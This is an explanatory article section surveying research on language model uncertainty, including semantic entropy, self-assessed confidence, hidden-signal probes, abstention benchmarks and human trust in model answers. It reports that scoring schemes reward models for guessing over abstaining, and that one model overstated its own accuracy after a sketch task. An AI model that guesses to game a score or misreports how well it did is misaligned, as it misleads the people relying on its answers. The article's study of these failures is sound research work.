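The simplest measure of a language model's uncertainty is the probability it gives to its answer. This measure can work well for multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that before its final training stages, GPT-4 was well calibrated on a test of academic subjects, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. The later training that made it a better assistant reduced its calibration.

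Open-ended answers are harder, because the same answer can take many forms. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 20% of the time. The entropy of these sentences is about 1.5 bits, which looks like considerable doubt, but they all mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sample several answers, group those that imply each other, and calculate the entropy of the groups $c$:

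$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is zero in the example, but would be 0.72 bits if the third answer were "Lyon". Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy. Like a vote among several chains of thought, it can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

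We can also ask the model how sure it is. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that when large models judged their own proposed answers, the probability they gave to "true" was a useful guide to whether the answers were right. It also found that models trained to predict whether they would know an answer made less well-calibrated predictions on new kinds of question, where a warning would be most useful. Confidence stated in words may be cruder. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) found that models of the time mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right.

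Another approach is to look inside the model. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained a simple linear formula to estimate semantic entropy from a model's hidden signals, without sampling many answers. This formula worked better on new question sets than one trained directly to predict whether answers were right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku that distinguish known names from unknown ones. By default, the model declined to answer questions about people, but recognising a name suppressed this response. When the researchers activated the signals for a known answer, the model claimed that an invented person played chess.

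This mechanism can also go wrong without interference. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he hadn't written. The researcher's name was familiar even though the requested fact was not, much as the base-9 sum is unfamiliar even though its digits are ordinary.

### Questions without an answer

Some questions cannot be answered, such as how old a captain is if he has 26 sheep and 10 goats. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that included questions with missing information, false premises and unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science. This fits the finding that models' written reasoning contains less self-checking on less structured problems, though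 the two studies measured different things.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, partly blame how developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model that is right with probability $p$ expects

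$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

points, so it should answer only if $p$ is above 75%.

In an example OpenAI published alongside that paper, o4-mini answered 24% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered slightly fewer correctly (22%), but it abstained on 52% and answered 26% incorrectly. So a developer can change how often a model abstains without making it much more knowledgeable. These results cover models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may abstain at quite different rates.

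### Confidence in people and models

People also misjudge what they know. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave people and several chatbots the same kinds of task, such as predicting American football results, answering trivia questions and identifying sketches. Both groups estimated how many answers they would get right before each task, and how many they had got right afterwards. Both tended to be overconfident, and the best models judged their accuracy about as well as people did.

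The clearest difference was that, after attempting the task, people usually lowered an estimate that had been too high, whereas some models did not. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14. ChatGPT identified about as many sketches as people did, so Gemini's result isn't typical of models in general. The researchers collected the data over about two years, and the models are now old. Estimating a total after 20 questions is also different from noticing that one question is unfamiliar.

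When a system passes a case to a person, the outcome also depends on how much confidence that person has in the system. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their judgements improved when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's internal probability. Even a detector that works well can therefore fail to prevent mistakes if the system doesn't show the person how doubtful the answer is.
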